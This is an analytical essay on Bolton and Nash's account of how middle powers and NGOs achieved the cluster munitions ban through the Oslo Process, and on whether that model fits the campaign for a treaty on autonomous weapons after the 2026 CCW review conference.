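# Bolton and Nash on the coalition of middle powers and NGOs behind the cluster munitions ban, and its use as a model for AI campaigns

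## What Bolton and Nash argued about middle powers and campaign groups

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of cluster munitions, which are bombs, shells and rockets that open and scatter many small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, reported that 107 governments adopted the text in Dublin on 30 May 2008, though the political scientist Margarita Petrova notes that the United States, Russia and China opposed the initiative. Bolton and Nash (2010), in *The Role of Middle Power-NGO Coalitions in Global Policy*, used the campaign for the ban as a case study of what medium-sized states and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) can achieve together. Matthew Bolton is a political scientist, and Thomas Nash was running the NGO side of the campaign at the time.

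The coalition's success needs explaining because neither partner had significant military or economic power to force governments to act, and at the start they had little official support. The fullest scholarly account is *Understanding international efforts to address the humanitarian impacts of cluster munitions, 2003-08*, a doctoral thesis by Borrie (2012), a UN researcher who took part in the process. Borrie found that in 2003 most states in the usual negotiating forum regarded the weapon as legitimate and useful, and that even supporters of a ban saw no serious prospect of one. Between 2006 and the end of 2008, dozens of governments went from defending cluster munitions to supporting a comprehensive ban, according to The Monitor's *Banning Cluster Munitions*.

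### The weapon and the forum

A single cluster munition attack may release hundreds or many thousands of submunitions. In *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a legal note for the United Nations, Riordan explains the military appeal with the example of an airstrip. Defenders can quickly fill the single crater left by a large bomb, but a cluster munition may leave hundreds, which take days to repair. The weapon also suits an attacker who does not know exactly where the enemy is, because it covers a wide area with fewer aircraft.

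Cluster munitions harm civilians both during an attack and afterwards. During the attack, the submunitions hit whoever is in the area. Riordan points out that civilians are almost always present in modern conflicts, so a commander can rarely use the weapons only where there are none. Afterwards, submunitions that failed to explode stay on the ground for years and detonate easily, much like mines. Many are shiny and brightly coloured, and children mistake them for toys. In the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, up to 4 million submunitions fell on Lebanon, and the thousands that did not explode made farmland unusable and schools and markets dangerous.

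The obvious place to negotiate about cluster munitions was the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty whose members meet in Geneva. They decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no participating state objects. The rule also applies to opening negotiations, so a state that opposes a ban can keep talks from starting. Riordan describes five years of effort that ended when the attempt to get a negotiating mandate stalled in this way. Norway then took the matter outside the CCW, into what became the Oslo Process.

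The CCW's consensus rule protects whoever is content with the status quo, not only powerful states. Before 2008 it protected the states that owned cluster munitions, and afterwards it protected supporters of the treaty banning them. In November 2011, the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and others pressed the CCW to adopt a weaker agreement on the weapons. Costa Rica, speaking for 50 states, rejected the draft, and Nash (2011), in *We are all Costa Ricans today*, celebrated the rejection as almost a second ban.

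### Which states count as middle powers

Bolton and Nash use "middle powers" for medium-sized wealthy states, but other writers use the term more loosely. Patrick (2026), in *The Middle Power Moment*, traces it to Giovanni Botero, a sixteenth-century Italian diplomat who described a class of states between the great and the small, strong enough to stand without help. Australian and Canadian diplomats revived the term after the Second World War to claim a role for their countries in the new United Nations. Patrick finds no agreed definition or list of middle powers. The most usable description he offers comes from Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, who says a middle power cannot impose its preferences on the world, or even on its region, but has the diplomatic capacity and record of leadership to influence particular fields.

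The vagueness matters in practice when someone tries to organise these states. In a January 2026 speech, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called on middle powers to build a new international order but did not specify which countries he meant. Dória and de Carvalho (2026) argue in *Whose Middle Power Moment?* that if he meant the Western countries that usually carry the label, the speech had little to offer Brazil, South Africa or Indonesia.

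Not all of the states behind the cluster munitions ban fit the wealthy-state definition either. Norway, Austria, Ireland and New Zealand do, but Riordan also counts Mexico, Peru and the Holy See among the leaders of the Oslo Process. The Acronym Institute's phrase "small and medium-sized states" seems more accurate. Wealth mattered for funding the process, but a state evidently did not need to be wealthy to lead it.

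### The landmine precedent

The coalition had a model in the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which like-minded governments and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, an NGO alliance, had obtained through the Ottawa Process. According to The Broker's *Bottom-up arms control*, Canada and Norway set up their own negotiating forum outside the UN and then presented the UN with the finished result. The United States did not join the 100 states that adopted the text, and China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia did not take part in the negotiations.

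People disagreed about whether the success of the campaign to ban landmines could be repeated. Jody Williams, the leading landmine campaigner, saw the partnership of states and NGOs as an important precedent. Borrie reports that some British policy makers thought it a fluke that owed much to the peculiarities of landmines, the spirit of the times and the death of Princess Diana shortly before the final negotiations. Academics had begun to generalise from the partnership well before the cluster munitions ban. Contributors to *Reframing the Agenda* (2003), a book on NGOs and middle powers in security policy, claimed benefits from such cooperation on child soldiers, small arms and nuclear weapons as well as on landmines and cluster bombs.

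The partnership between middle powers and NGOs was already known when Bolton and Nash wrote about it. They described its second full success, the cluster munitions ban. Borrie lists several ways the Oslo Process differed from the Ottawa Process, which banned landmines: it ran alongside talks in the CCW rather than after them, a different set of states steered it, and both its supporters and its likely opponents had learned from the landmine campaign.

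### What each partner contributes

Bolton and Nash's argument centres on a division of labour between states and NGOs. In their account, states represent the coalition's interests in international negotiations and conferences, provide donor funding and offer diplomatic support. NGOs do research on the ground, supply technical expertise, lobby governments, mobilise public opinion and attract media coverage.

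The two lists hardly overlap, which is why Bolton and Nash speak of comparative advantage, the economists' term for the gain from letting each party do what it does relatively best. Unlike an NGO, a foreign ministry can sign a treaty and bind its country to it, but it rarely has staff who have spent months among people living with unexploded submunitions, and it risks damaging relations with an ally by publicly embarrassing it. Evidence that an NGO collects in a Lebanese village can change international law only if a government brings it into treaty negotiations. A government that wants a ban needs that evidence, as well as pressure on other governments that it cannot easily apply itself.

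Nash's own work is an example of cooperation between campaigners and middle powers. According to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Campaigners grateful to outgoing CMC coordinator* (2011), he documented the effects of Israel's cluster munitions in Lebanon, including during the 2006 war, and then worked closely with the Norwegian government as it launched the Oslo Process.

Bolton and Nash argue more broadly that governments now share global policymaking with NGOs and companies, and that whoever wants a result has to master "network diplomacy", which means negotiating a wide range of relationships with all of these at once. They add that coalitions of middle powers and international NGOs are becoming more influential in creating international law and humanitarian norms, though two weapons bans in eleven years are rather weak evidence of a trend.

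### The practical advice

Bolton and Nash use the case to recommend that other campaigns build strong links between states and civil society at every level, with officials, parliamentarians and politicians. Officials draft a delegation's instructions and sit through the meetings, parliamentarians can pass a national law before any treaty exists, and a minister can overrule a reluctant defence ministry. A campaign that knows only the diplomats in Geneva depends on people who may have no authority to change their country's position. It also helps if some people have worked for both governments and NGOs. Borrie cites research by Petrova on Belgium and Norway, where many individuals in government and in NGOs had moved from the landmine campaign to the one on cluster munitions. Nash had worked for the New Zealand and Canadian foreign ministries before he coordinated NGOs, according to the European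 Leadership Network's *Thomas Nash*.

Because the coalition lacks the means to coerce others, it has to persuade them. Bolton and Nash name several ways to do this: reframing the debate, gathering and publicising credible data, shifting the burden of proof, and working both in back rooms and through the media.

Campaigners reframed the debate over cluster munitions, which governments had treated mainly as a question of military usefulness. In a passage that Borrie quotes, Bolton and Nash explain that states would always have "an abstract and hypothetical advantage" on that question, since a defence ministry can always imagine a battle in which the weapon would be needed. The campaigners therefore demanded concrete examples of military benefit from actual use. Where governments provided none, the campaigners kept collecting evidence of harm to civilians.

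Asking governments for cases in which they really needed a weapon also shifts the burden of proof. Ordinarily, those who want a weapon banned must show that it does more harm than good, and its owners can wait. Once the owners have to show that the weapon was needed, a lack of evidence counts against them. The tactic depends on good data, because the campaign will soon have to defend its own facts. Private and public persuasion plausibly support each other, because publicity puts pressure on a government to change its position and private talks let it do so without seeming to give in.

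Bolton and Nash also think NGOs contribute most when they present a united front across a diverse range of organisations. Unity matters because a government that dislikes the main demand will look for an NGO willing to settle for less. Diversity gets the demand heard in more places. The coalition that Nash coordinated grew to 300 NGOs, according to Massey University's *Disarmament campaigner in social entrepreneur role*. In an interview published in 2014 by UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, Nash called the coalition's mix of organisations, cultures and languages an important asset. But each additional member makes unity harder, since one more organisation has to agree.

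Bolton and Nash also want NGOs to include, and take direction from, the people directly affected by the problem. For cluster munitions, this meant survivors and others from contaminated areas. The case for this is partly moral and partly tactical. On the tactical side, they link survivors' participation to the argument about burden of proof, because a delegate who speaks of a hypothetical battle has a harder time when someone who lost a leg to a submunition is in the room.

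Finally, Bolton and Nash recommend that NGOs keep some independence from their government and other donors. If states fund the NGOs that are supposed to push them further than they want to go, the campaign is taking money from some of its own targets. Bolton and Nash were probably right to ask for only some independence, since a coalition that refused all government money would have given up one of the main things states had to offer.

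### How far one insider's account can be trusted

Nash became coordinator of the Cluster Munition Coalition in 2004, a year after it was founded, and stepped down on 31 January 2011, so he still held the post when the article appeared. He also co-founded Article 36, a London NGO that works on nuclear weapons and on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. Bolton, now a professor at Pace University in New York, has a longer academic record, but according to Pace University's *Matthew Bolton*, he has also worked for more than 20 years with UN and NGO efforts on landmines, cluster munitions and related subjects. The same page lists his earlier research on mine clearance in countries such as Bosnia, Laos and Afghanistan.

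The article is strong evidence of the campaigners' intentions and tactics, because participants know things that an outsider would struggle to reconstruct. For example, conference records might show what campaigners said, but would hardly explain why they decided not to fight over military usefulness. The article is weaker evidence of what caused the result, because people who have won a long campaign tend to credit their own actions. Nash later showed the same confidence in the UNA-UK interview, where he said that the coalition model had delivered bans on landmines and cluster bombs, and that he thought it would also deliver bans on nuclear weapons and "killer robots".

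Borrie, who acknowledges that he took part in the events, studied them using nearly 90 interviews, hundreds of documents and about 60 leaked American diplomatic cables. He still declined to say what led the British prime minister to join the treaty, or why Japan reversed its position between mid-2007 and mid-2008, and he presented his work as an attempt to understand one case, not to predict others. He also calls Bolton and Nash's treatment of reframing among states "cursory" and objects that they never define it. This seems a serious gap, because reframing comes first in their advice on persuasion, and without a definition a campaign cannot tell whether it has reframed the issue or is merely repeating itself to people who already agree.

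A deeper problem is that there is only one case, and it succeeded. Finding out which recommendations mattered would require campaigns that followed them and failed, or ignored them and won. Other explanations also fit the same events. Petrova argues that new norms can take off *because* great powers oppose them. If so, American, Russian and Chinese hostility partly helped the ban, which changes the puzzle Bolton and Nash set out to solve. Borrie discusses the scholar Cooper's view that both bans owed as much to changes in military technology and the arms trade as to humanitarian NGOs. On that reading, the campaigners won because Western armed forces were already moving away from these weapons, and the same tactics would achieve much less against a weapon those forces expect to need.

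## Building the coalition and choosing where to negotiate

### Where the campaigners came from

The Cluster Munition Coalition grew directly out of the landmine campaign. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen (2019), in *Targeting Lethal Weapons*, studied six disarmament campaigns, using links between the organisations' websites, interviews with campaigners and the careers of individual staff. They found that the coalition's steering group, formed in 2003, consisted of the landmine campaign's steering committee plus the peace group PAX. Other landmine campaigners, including Amnesty International and Norwegian People's Aid, joined later. Part of their explanation is that an alliance takes a lot of time and trust to build, but once its members know how to work together, they can take on a similar weapon with fairly little effort.

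The change of target was less smooth than this suggests. In 1997 the Mennonite Central Committee, a church aid agency that had worked among unexploded bombs in Laos, hoped to get cluster munitions into the landmine treaty. Borrie (2009) recounts in *Unacceptable Harm*, a history of the cluster munitions ban, that Human Rights Watch, one of the better-funded NGOs in the field, warned that adding this demand could endanger the landmine ban. After NATO dropped cluster bombs on Kosovo in 1999, Human Rights Watch asked for a moratorium, not a ban. Some other landmine campaigners wanted to campaign against anti-vehicle mines next. The NGOs therefore had to argue for several years before they formed the united front that Bolton and Nash recommend.

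Nash began working for the New Zealand foreign ministry in late 2000, when its disarmament mission in Geneva hired him at 21, mainly because he spoke fluent French. Borrie, the main historian of the process, was one of the two negotiators he supported there, and is therefore a former colleague of Nash, the campaign's coordinator.

### Who did what, and who paid

Norway led a core group that also included Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Peru and the Holy See. These governments invited the other states, wrote the successive drafts of the treaty and hosted all five main negotiating conferences, which Riordan places in Oslo, Lima, Vienna, Wellington and Dublin.

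The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) did much of the preparatory work before the coalition existed. In September 2000 it brought governments and NGOs together at Nyon, near Geneva, to discuss two reports, one on the technical problem by a former British Army bomb disposal expert and one on the consequences in Kosovo by a former ICRC lawyer. At that stage the ICRC wanted states to fit submunitions with self-destruct devices and stop using them against military targets in populated areas, but it did not ask for a ban. One participant later told Borrie that the whole Oslo Process grew out of the work that began at Nyon. UN agencies also took part in the conferences.

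Norway and other governments paid for independent research on cluster munitions, which Borrie thinks was important in changing how governments discussed the weapon. Norway also paid for Borrie's own book. He writes that Norwegian officials sincerely believed independent research produced the best findings, but he may be biased on this point because Norway funded his work.

The NGOs' behaviour at the Oslo conference is better evidence of their independence. They were openly disappointed that the declaration Norway was promoting did not call for national moratoriums, according to Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Treaty Effort Moving Ahead*. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch, who co-chaired the coalition, told the delegates that the CCW was a potential "pitfall", while Norway was taking care not to criticise it. Human Rights Watch takes no government money by policy, so at least one of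 the coalition's leaders had no Norwegian grant to lose. But these disagreements were fairly mild, and they do not show what the NGOs would have done if Norway had settled for a much weaker treaty.

### Five years in the CCW

In 2001 the Netherlands led the effort to get the CCW to address unexploded munitions. It wanted the support of the large military states, and in March it held an informal meeting in The Hague for governments and the ICRC, without the NGOs. Borrie mentions speculation that certain large states were still unhappy about losing control of the landmine issue. In December the CCW's five-yearly review conference told a group of government experts to "discuss ways and means" of addressing explosive remnants of war, munitions that remain dangerous after fighting ends.

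This got cluster munitions onto the agenda, but only as one source of dangerous debris, so the obvious remedies were clearance and better fuzes. Switzerland proposed that at least 98 per cent of submunitions should destroy or deactivate themselves. One observer noted that Swiss military experts claimed a failure rate of no more than 2 per cent for Switzerland's own submunitions. Questioning the weapon itself was much harder. When two Mennonite researchers presented their findings on Laos in 2000, a Pentagon official asked them which bombs he should use instead, which was awkward for them to answer because they were pacifists. The NGOs sat at the back of the room and usually spoke after the governments had finished.

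In November 2003 the talks led the CCW's members to adopt Protocol V, which deals with clearing unexploded munitions after a conflict. Riordan points out that the protocol did not restrict the development or use of cluster munitions.

Israel bombarded southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006, about three months before the next review conference. Delegates arrived with fresh evidence of the harm, and the UN Secretary-General urged them to agree on new rules. Several states proposed a mandate to negotiate a binding agreement, but the conference agreed only that experts should meet again to consider how existing law applied. According to Arms Control Today, the United States and Russia had repeatedly blocked negotiations.

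On the last day, 17 November 2006, Norway announced that it would organise a conference outside the CCW. The timing probably helped, since governments loyal to the CCW had just watched it fail. Norway also moved quickly, and its conference opened just over three months later.

### The design of the Oslo Process

Norway invited states that had shown willingness to work towards a binding agreement. Of the 49 that came to Oslo on 22 and 23 February 2007, 46 endorsed the declaration. China, India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia and the United States stayed away. Japan, Poland and Romania attended but declined to sign, all saying roughly that they preferred to work through the CCW. Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Finland and Egypt signed, although all had expressed reservations beforehand.

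Two features of the text made it easier for states to sign. Signatories promised to prohibit cluster munitions "that cause unacceptable harm to civilians" but left the decision about which ones those were for later, so Ireland and Mexico, which wanted to outlaw all of them, could sign alongside Britain, which wanted to keep some. Norway also added a line saying states should keep addressing the problem in all relevant forums, so nobody had to renounce the CCW to join. Britain thanked Norway for the change, and Germany kept drafting a proposal for the CCW.

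The declaration set a deadline of the end of 2008. Sweden called this an "ambition", and Canada, Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands made similar statements. States nevertheless adopted the treaty seven months early. Unlike an open-ended discussion in the CCW, the deadline gave Norway a reason to keep calling meetings and made delay easy to see.

Meanwhile the core group worked to bring in more countries. By mid-March 2007 only Cambodia had newly volunteered. Regional meetings followed in Phnom Penh, San José, Brussels, Livingstone in Zambia and Mexico City, along with one in Belgrade for states affected by cluster munitions. Sponsors paid for delegates from poorer countries to travel. Attendance at the main conferences rose from 49 countries in Oslo to 67 in Lima in May and 138 in Vienna in December.

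The core group also controlled the treaty text. It circulated a draft before each conference and revised it afterwards. At Wellington in February 2008, it left its draft unchanged and collected proposed amendments in a separate document. The draft then became the basic proposal at Dublin, so a government that wanted an exception had to win support for adding it.

The Wellington conference also limited full participation in the final negotiations, held in Dublin, to states that had subscribed to the Wellington Declaration, which committed them to negotiating a ban. Other states could only observe. Eighty-two states adopted the declaration at the conference and 107 took part in Dublin, so at least 25 signed up in the three months between. The requirement made it hard for a government to join the talks simply to stop them, as governments could in the CCW.

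The rules for Dublin also let delegates settle a matter of substance by a two-thirds vote if they could not reach general agreement. With all 107 states present and voting, it would have taken 36 to defeat a proposal, whereas a single state can block one in the CCW. The states adopted the final text by acclamation, without needing a vote. But the rule presumably affected the bargaining, because a delegation that refused every compromise would have needed 35 others to do the same to block the text.

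### The same choice for autonomous weapons

In 2012, two years after their article appeared, Bolton and Nash applied the model to a new weapon. *Ban autonomous armed robots*, written with Nash's Article 36 colleague Richard Moyes, called for a red line at fully autonomous targeting. They compared autonomous weapons with landmines because both respond with force to a signal, such as the pressure of a foot or a shape on an infrared sensor. On 23 April 2013 in London, a coalition of NGOs launched the campaign now called Stop Killer Robots.

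Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen find the campaign's launch puzzling. Nobody had fully developed the weapons, so there were no victims, and some people in the humanitarian field thought robots might reduce civilian harm. No state was sponsoring the campaign, whereas Canada had backed the landmine campaign and Norway the one on cluster munitions. They conclude that the timing of such campaigns depends less on political opportunity than on when experienced campaigners have spare time and resources, and on how they compete to be first to define a new issue.

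The careers of Nash and Moyes fit this account. The claim about spare resources fits the evidence less well because, as Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen themselves note, the same NGOs were already running campaigns on nuclear weapons and on explosive weapons in towns. The overlap in personnel also doesn't show that people were pursuing their careers, since those who had spent a decade working on weapons that explode when someone touches them were likely anyway to be among the first to worry about machines that choose their own targets.

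States took up autonomous weapons in the CCW almost at once. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, followed by a formal Group of Governmental Experts that states have reconvened every year since. In 2023 they gave the group a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Netherlands' Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament, calls this mandate a carefully crafted formula. It let supporters of a treaty start writing one while opponents could still say they had not agreed to one.

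Outside the CCW, support was growing quickly. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC jointly urged states to conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and delegates repeated the call at a meeting described in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions. Voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty does, but Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries that supported a binding instrument in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026).

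The experts finished on time, adopting their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as the group's chair told the United Nations (2026). In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch complains that the report did not reflect all the group's progress, but accepts it as a sufficient basis for negotiations. The only remaining step was for the review conference in November to mandate negotiations.

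### The November 2026 review conference

A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to do it in one year. Halfway through the week, the Stop Killer Robots campaign announced the extent of that support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the CCW, they would have been well over the 86 needed for two-thirds of its 128 members.

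Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal to negotiate a protocol was weakened. By Thursday evening someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday the protocol became a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain. During the night it became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption was dropped. Around two in the morning the majority offered to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

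Løvold advocates a treaty and relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but his central point has independent support. The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thoni, confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Thoni described the outcome more positively, saying that states had agreed to elaborate an international instrument over the next two years and would work out which weapons to forbid and which to regulate. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) reports that whether the text will be legally binding depends on a later recommendation from the experts.

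This is more than the CCW offered on cluster munitions in 2006, when it agreed only to discuss existing law. States now have a text and a date, but the consensus rule still applies, so Russia or the United States can object again in 2028. The majority made repeated concessions to keep both countries' support, and got neither a commitment to a treaty nor a limit on future objections.

### Leaving or staying

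People in the field were debating an exit well before this. Human Rights Watch published a report on alternative processes in 2022, and the political scientist Charli Carpenter has argued for moving the negotiations. Løvold now also concludes that states serious about rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. They could copy Norway and hold independent conferences, or ask the General Assembly, where no single state has a veto, to convene negotiations.

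Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, political scientists who have studied the campaign's strategy, advise it to stay in the CCW and contest the consensus rule. The states most likely to build these weapons already take part in the CCW, and a treaty negotiated elsewhere may never bind them. But the states that benefit from the rule would have to give it up, or the majority would have to overrule them and risk a walkout. After November, it is hard to see what would persuade Russia to give up the rule.

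Article 8 of the CCW offers a partial way around this. As Stop Killer Robots explains, any state or group of states can propose a protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree, currently at least 65, a negotiating conference follows, which every state may attend. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate based on the experts' text.

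That count overstates how close they are. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to move towards negotiations "within the CCW" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Some of them may be as attached to that forum as Japan, Poland and Romania were in 2007, and unwilling to use a procedure that overrides its most powerful members. Article 8 also requires a conference to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the original convention, which states adopted by consensus in 1980. Opponents could therefore claim a veto over adopting the protocol, even if they had been unable to block the start of negotiations.

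The case for negotiating outside the CCW seems stronger after November 2026 than before it, and the Oslo precedent suggests that states could do so without abandoning the CCW. In 2007 states worked in both forums, as Norway had worded its declaration to allow. The campaign has avoided taking sides. It told governments in August that the route mattered less than starting negotiations, and Human Rights Watch pressed for a mandate inside the CCW in September, four years after publishing on the alternatives. Goose could be blunter in 2007 because he was speaking at a conference that a government had already called.

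### Whether a sponsor has emerged

In 2019 Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen wrote that the campaign lacked a willing state sponsor. Several governments have since taken on parts of that role. Austria has led the resolutions in the General Assembly and hosted a large conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024. Brazil has gathered signatories for joint statements. The Netherlands chaired the expert group and guided its text through three years of revision, although a chair has to serve opponents as well as supporters.

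None of them seems to have done what Norway did in November 2006, when it named a date and a place for negotiations outside the CCW and accepted that its allies would be annoyed. A lack of supporters is not the obstacle, since Norway started with 46 states and more than 70 have already said they would negotiate on the existing text. A government that took this on would have to provide money, diplomats and a draft, knowing that the United States and Russia had both just resisted much less ambitious steps.

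## Winning the argument over what to ban

### From lawful use to unacceptable harm

The laws of war forbid attacks aimed at civilians, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. These rules apply to each attack separately, so governments that wanted to keep cluster munitions could say the weapons were lawful if commanders used them carefully. Borrie reports that Russia still took this view in November 2007, when it was willing to "clarify" existing rules but saw no need for new ones. Under these rules, campaigners had to show that particular strikes were unlawful, usually without knowing what the commander had known.

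The Oslo Declaration's test of "unacceptable harm" shifted attention from how commanders used cluster munitions to the harm the weapons had caused. The question became whether any type of cluster munition avoided such harm. Many Western signatories thought some did. They expected to scrap their old stocks and keep newer submunitions with a self-destruct device, a back-up that should set off the explosive if the main fuze fails. Britain coined the term "dumb cluster munitions" for the ones it was willing to give up.

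The campaigners took about five weeks after the Oslo conference to agree on their own demand. Nash and several others wanted to call openly for a ban on all cluster munitions. Goose, of Human Rights Watch, worried that the coalition would lose credibility if it seemed to change its goal as soon as governments had caught up. They settled on a text that described cluster munitions in general as unreliable and inaccurate, and they called it an "update".

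In May 2007 the NGO Handicap International published a report that counted 13,306 confirmed casualties of cluster munitions, about 98 per cent of them civilians. Armies rarely tell NGOs about their own losses, so the true civilian share may be lower. Even the report's highest estimate of total casualties, 100,000, was far below the likely number of landmine victims. The figures therefore worked best as an argument for acting before more countries acquired and used the weapon.

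Survivors had little voice in the CCW. At the Belgrade conference for affected states in October 2007, they spoke directly to governments, among them Slađan Vučković, a Serbian deminer injured by an American submunition. Handicap International organised the survivors as "Ban Advocates" and let them help decide their own roles, because some campaigners feared exploiting them. In Dublin, survivors in wheelchairs and on crutches sought out hesitant European ambassadors, and Borrie credits this lobbying with helping to secure the treaty's provisions on victim assistance.

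The comparison with landmines helped recruit governments. More than 150 states had already joined the mine ban. At an event marking the ban's tenth anniversary in September 2007, the Norwegian foreign minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, said he saw no reason why the same states should not join the effort on cluster munitions.

The campaign needed evidence about the best submunition on the market, because neither survivors' testimony nor the comparison with mines could defeat the argument for allowing newer models. A man's injury from an old submunition does not show that a new one is dangerous, and if the objection is that submunitions lie around like mines, a manufacturer can offer one that destroys itself.

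### The M85 study

The M85 is an Israeli artillery submunition weighing about 300 grams. Its producers had test results showing failure rates as low as 1 per cent, which, according to Norwegian People's Aid, persuaded many countries to buy it, including Norway. Israel fired M85s into Lebanon in 2006, alongside much larger numbers of older American submunitions, which made it possible to compare the advertised failure rate with what was on the ground.

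The comparison appeared in *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007). Colin King was a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Ove Dullum was chief scientist at Norway's defence research establishment, and Grethe Østern worked for Norwegian People's Aid and co-chaired the Cluster Munition Coalition. The Norwegian foreign ministry paid for the study, and Richard Moyes, then at the British NGO Landmine Action, edited it. The campaign therefore played a large part in producing its own best evidence, but governments could hardly dismiss King and Dullum as ignorant about weapons.

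The researchers started from 107 places where clearance teams had reported either the M85 or a near-identical submunition without self-destruct. They confirmed 19 as M85 sites and examined six in detail. At four of these, a specially trained team searched both the surface and the soil beneath. Each shell carried 49 submunitions, so the researchers could calculate a failure rate wherever they knew how many shells had landed. They could do this at three sites, where the rates were at least 9.6 per cent, 11.5 per cent and 12.2 per cent. They could not calculate a firm figure for the other three, but the rate was clearly well above 1 per cent. At one of them, at least 20 duds lay within an area 50 metres square. At the advertised failure rate of 1 per cent, about 40 shells would have had to hit the same spot to leave that many.

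An army relying on claims of a 1 to 2 per cent failure rate would expect 10 to 20 duds from 1,000 submunitions, whereas the Lebanese sites imply about 100. Britain had fired 102,802 M85s in Iraq in 2003, and commanders assumed that 0.74 per cent of them, or about 760, would fail. A Norwegian bomb disposal expert who worked there remembered two to four duds per shell, which would mean between 4,000 and 8,000 in total.

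British officials doubted that the Lebanese sites were representative, and King and colleagues concede in a footnote that a strike that left no duds would never have entered the clearance records. But this bias seems too small to explain the result. Suppose the true failure rate was 1 per cent and submunitions failed independently. About 61 per cent of single shells would then leave no duds and go unrecorded. The rest would average 1.3 duds each, an apparent failure rate of about 2.6 per cent. Failures probably cluster in particular shells, which would increase the distortion, but it would have to be very large to produce an apparent rate of 10 per cent. The researchers also left out shells that failed to open properly, which lowered their figures.

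The British objection is stronger against using 10 per cent as the average for the whole war. King and colleagues did not claim to have measured that average. They mention another site where a clearance organisation put the rate at 1.5 to 3 per cent after a quick visit, though it expected a fuller search to find more.

The researchers also explained why tests had been misleading. The M85 submunition uses the shell's spin to arm itself, but a larger firing charge makes the shell spin faster, which can damage the fuze. If this happens before the submunition has armed, the self-destruct device cannot work either. Tests also usually took place over hard ground, where the main fuze nearly always works, so they hardly tested the self-destruct device.

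A low failure rate can still leave many duds because each weapon contains so many submunitions. Østern, in *Basing Policy Responses on Field Realities*, gave the example of an American cluster bomb that holds 202 submunitions. At the same failure rate, an air force would have to drop 202 ordinary bombs to leave as many unexploded items as one of these.

The study's timing also helped. It was presented in December 2007 at the Vienna conference, where governments were discussing the definition, and Borrie thinks it had more immediate impact than perhaps any other study in the process. People have since revived the argument about better technology. Norwegian People's Aid reissued the study unchanged in 2025, and its *Notice of Re-Release* cites Lithuania's withdrawal from the treaty as a reason.

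### Banning the category first

Good evidence would have counted for less if the draft treaty had left campaigners to prove their case against each model. Germany had proposed such a text in the CCW in 2007. It would have banned "unreliable" cluster munitions, those with failure rates above 1 per cent, and allowed the others for another ten years. Armies and manufacturers would have kept measuring reliability in their own tests, and campaigners would have had to wait until the weapons were used in a war to show that the results were wrong.

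Nash and Moyes wanted the treaty to define all cluster munitions, ban them, and only then consider exclusions. In October 2007 Nash wrote to the core group that this would oblige states seeking exceptions to provide "a higher level of evidence". The draft for Vienna took the same approach. It prohibited cluster munitions without mentioning unacceptable harm and defined them as munitions that release explosive submunitions. Below the definition, it left three blank entries for possible exceptions.

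Don MacKay, the New Zealand ambassador who ran the talks on the definition, made governments defend their proposals in open meetings, with NGOs in the room. Some governments wanted to exempt weapons with self-destruct devices. Others wanted to exempt weapons that held few submunitions or were fired directly at a target. MacKay asked what each exemption would mean for civilians and often asked King for a technical opinion. Similar questions had already embarrassed weapon owners at a Red Cross meeting in April 2007. When experts there asked why Switzerland trusted its Israeli-made M85s, its representative could only answer that they were assembled in Switzerland.

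One exception for explosive submunitions survived, with five conditions. A weapon must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each must weigh more than four kilograms, be able to detect and attack a single target, destroy itself electronically if it fails, and have an electronic means of deactivating itself. The conditions on number and weight are enough to exclude the M85. The exception covers two European artillery shells, the French-Swedish BONUS and the German SMArt 155, each of which releases two submunitions that search for vehicles. An American weapon with similar sensors was still banned because it held too many submunitions and they were too light.

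The result suits European armies suspiciously well. France also obtained an upper weight limit that left its runway-attack weapon outside the definition. But the conditions do reflect what made cluster munitions dangerous, which is that they scattered many small explosives over an area. MacKay also put the burden of proof on both sides. He planned to ask states that opposed every exception what harm a given weapon had caused or would cause. Those states had much less evidence of harm from weapons that target individual vehicles than from the M85.

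Some campaigners were angry that their negotiators had conceded too much. Moyes and his colleagues would have preferred no exception, but they thought that refusing to discuss one would leave the wording to the governments that wanted the widest one. They were probably right, given how narrow the exception turned out to be.

### How Britain ran out of arguments

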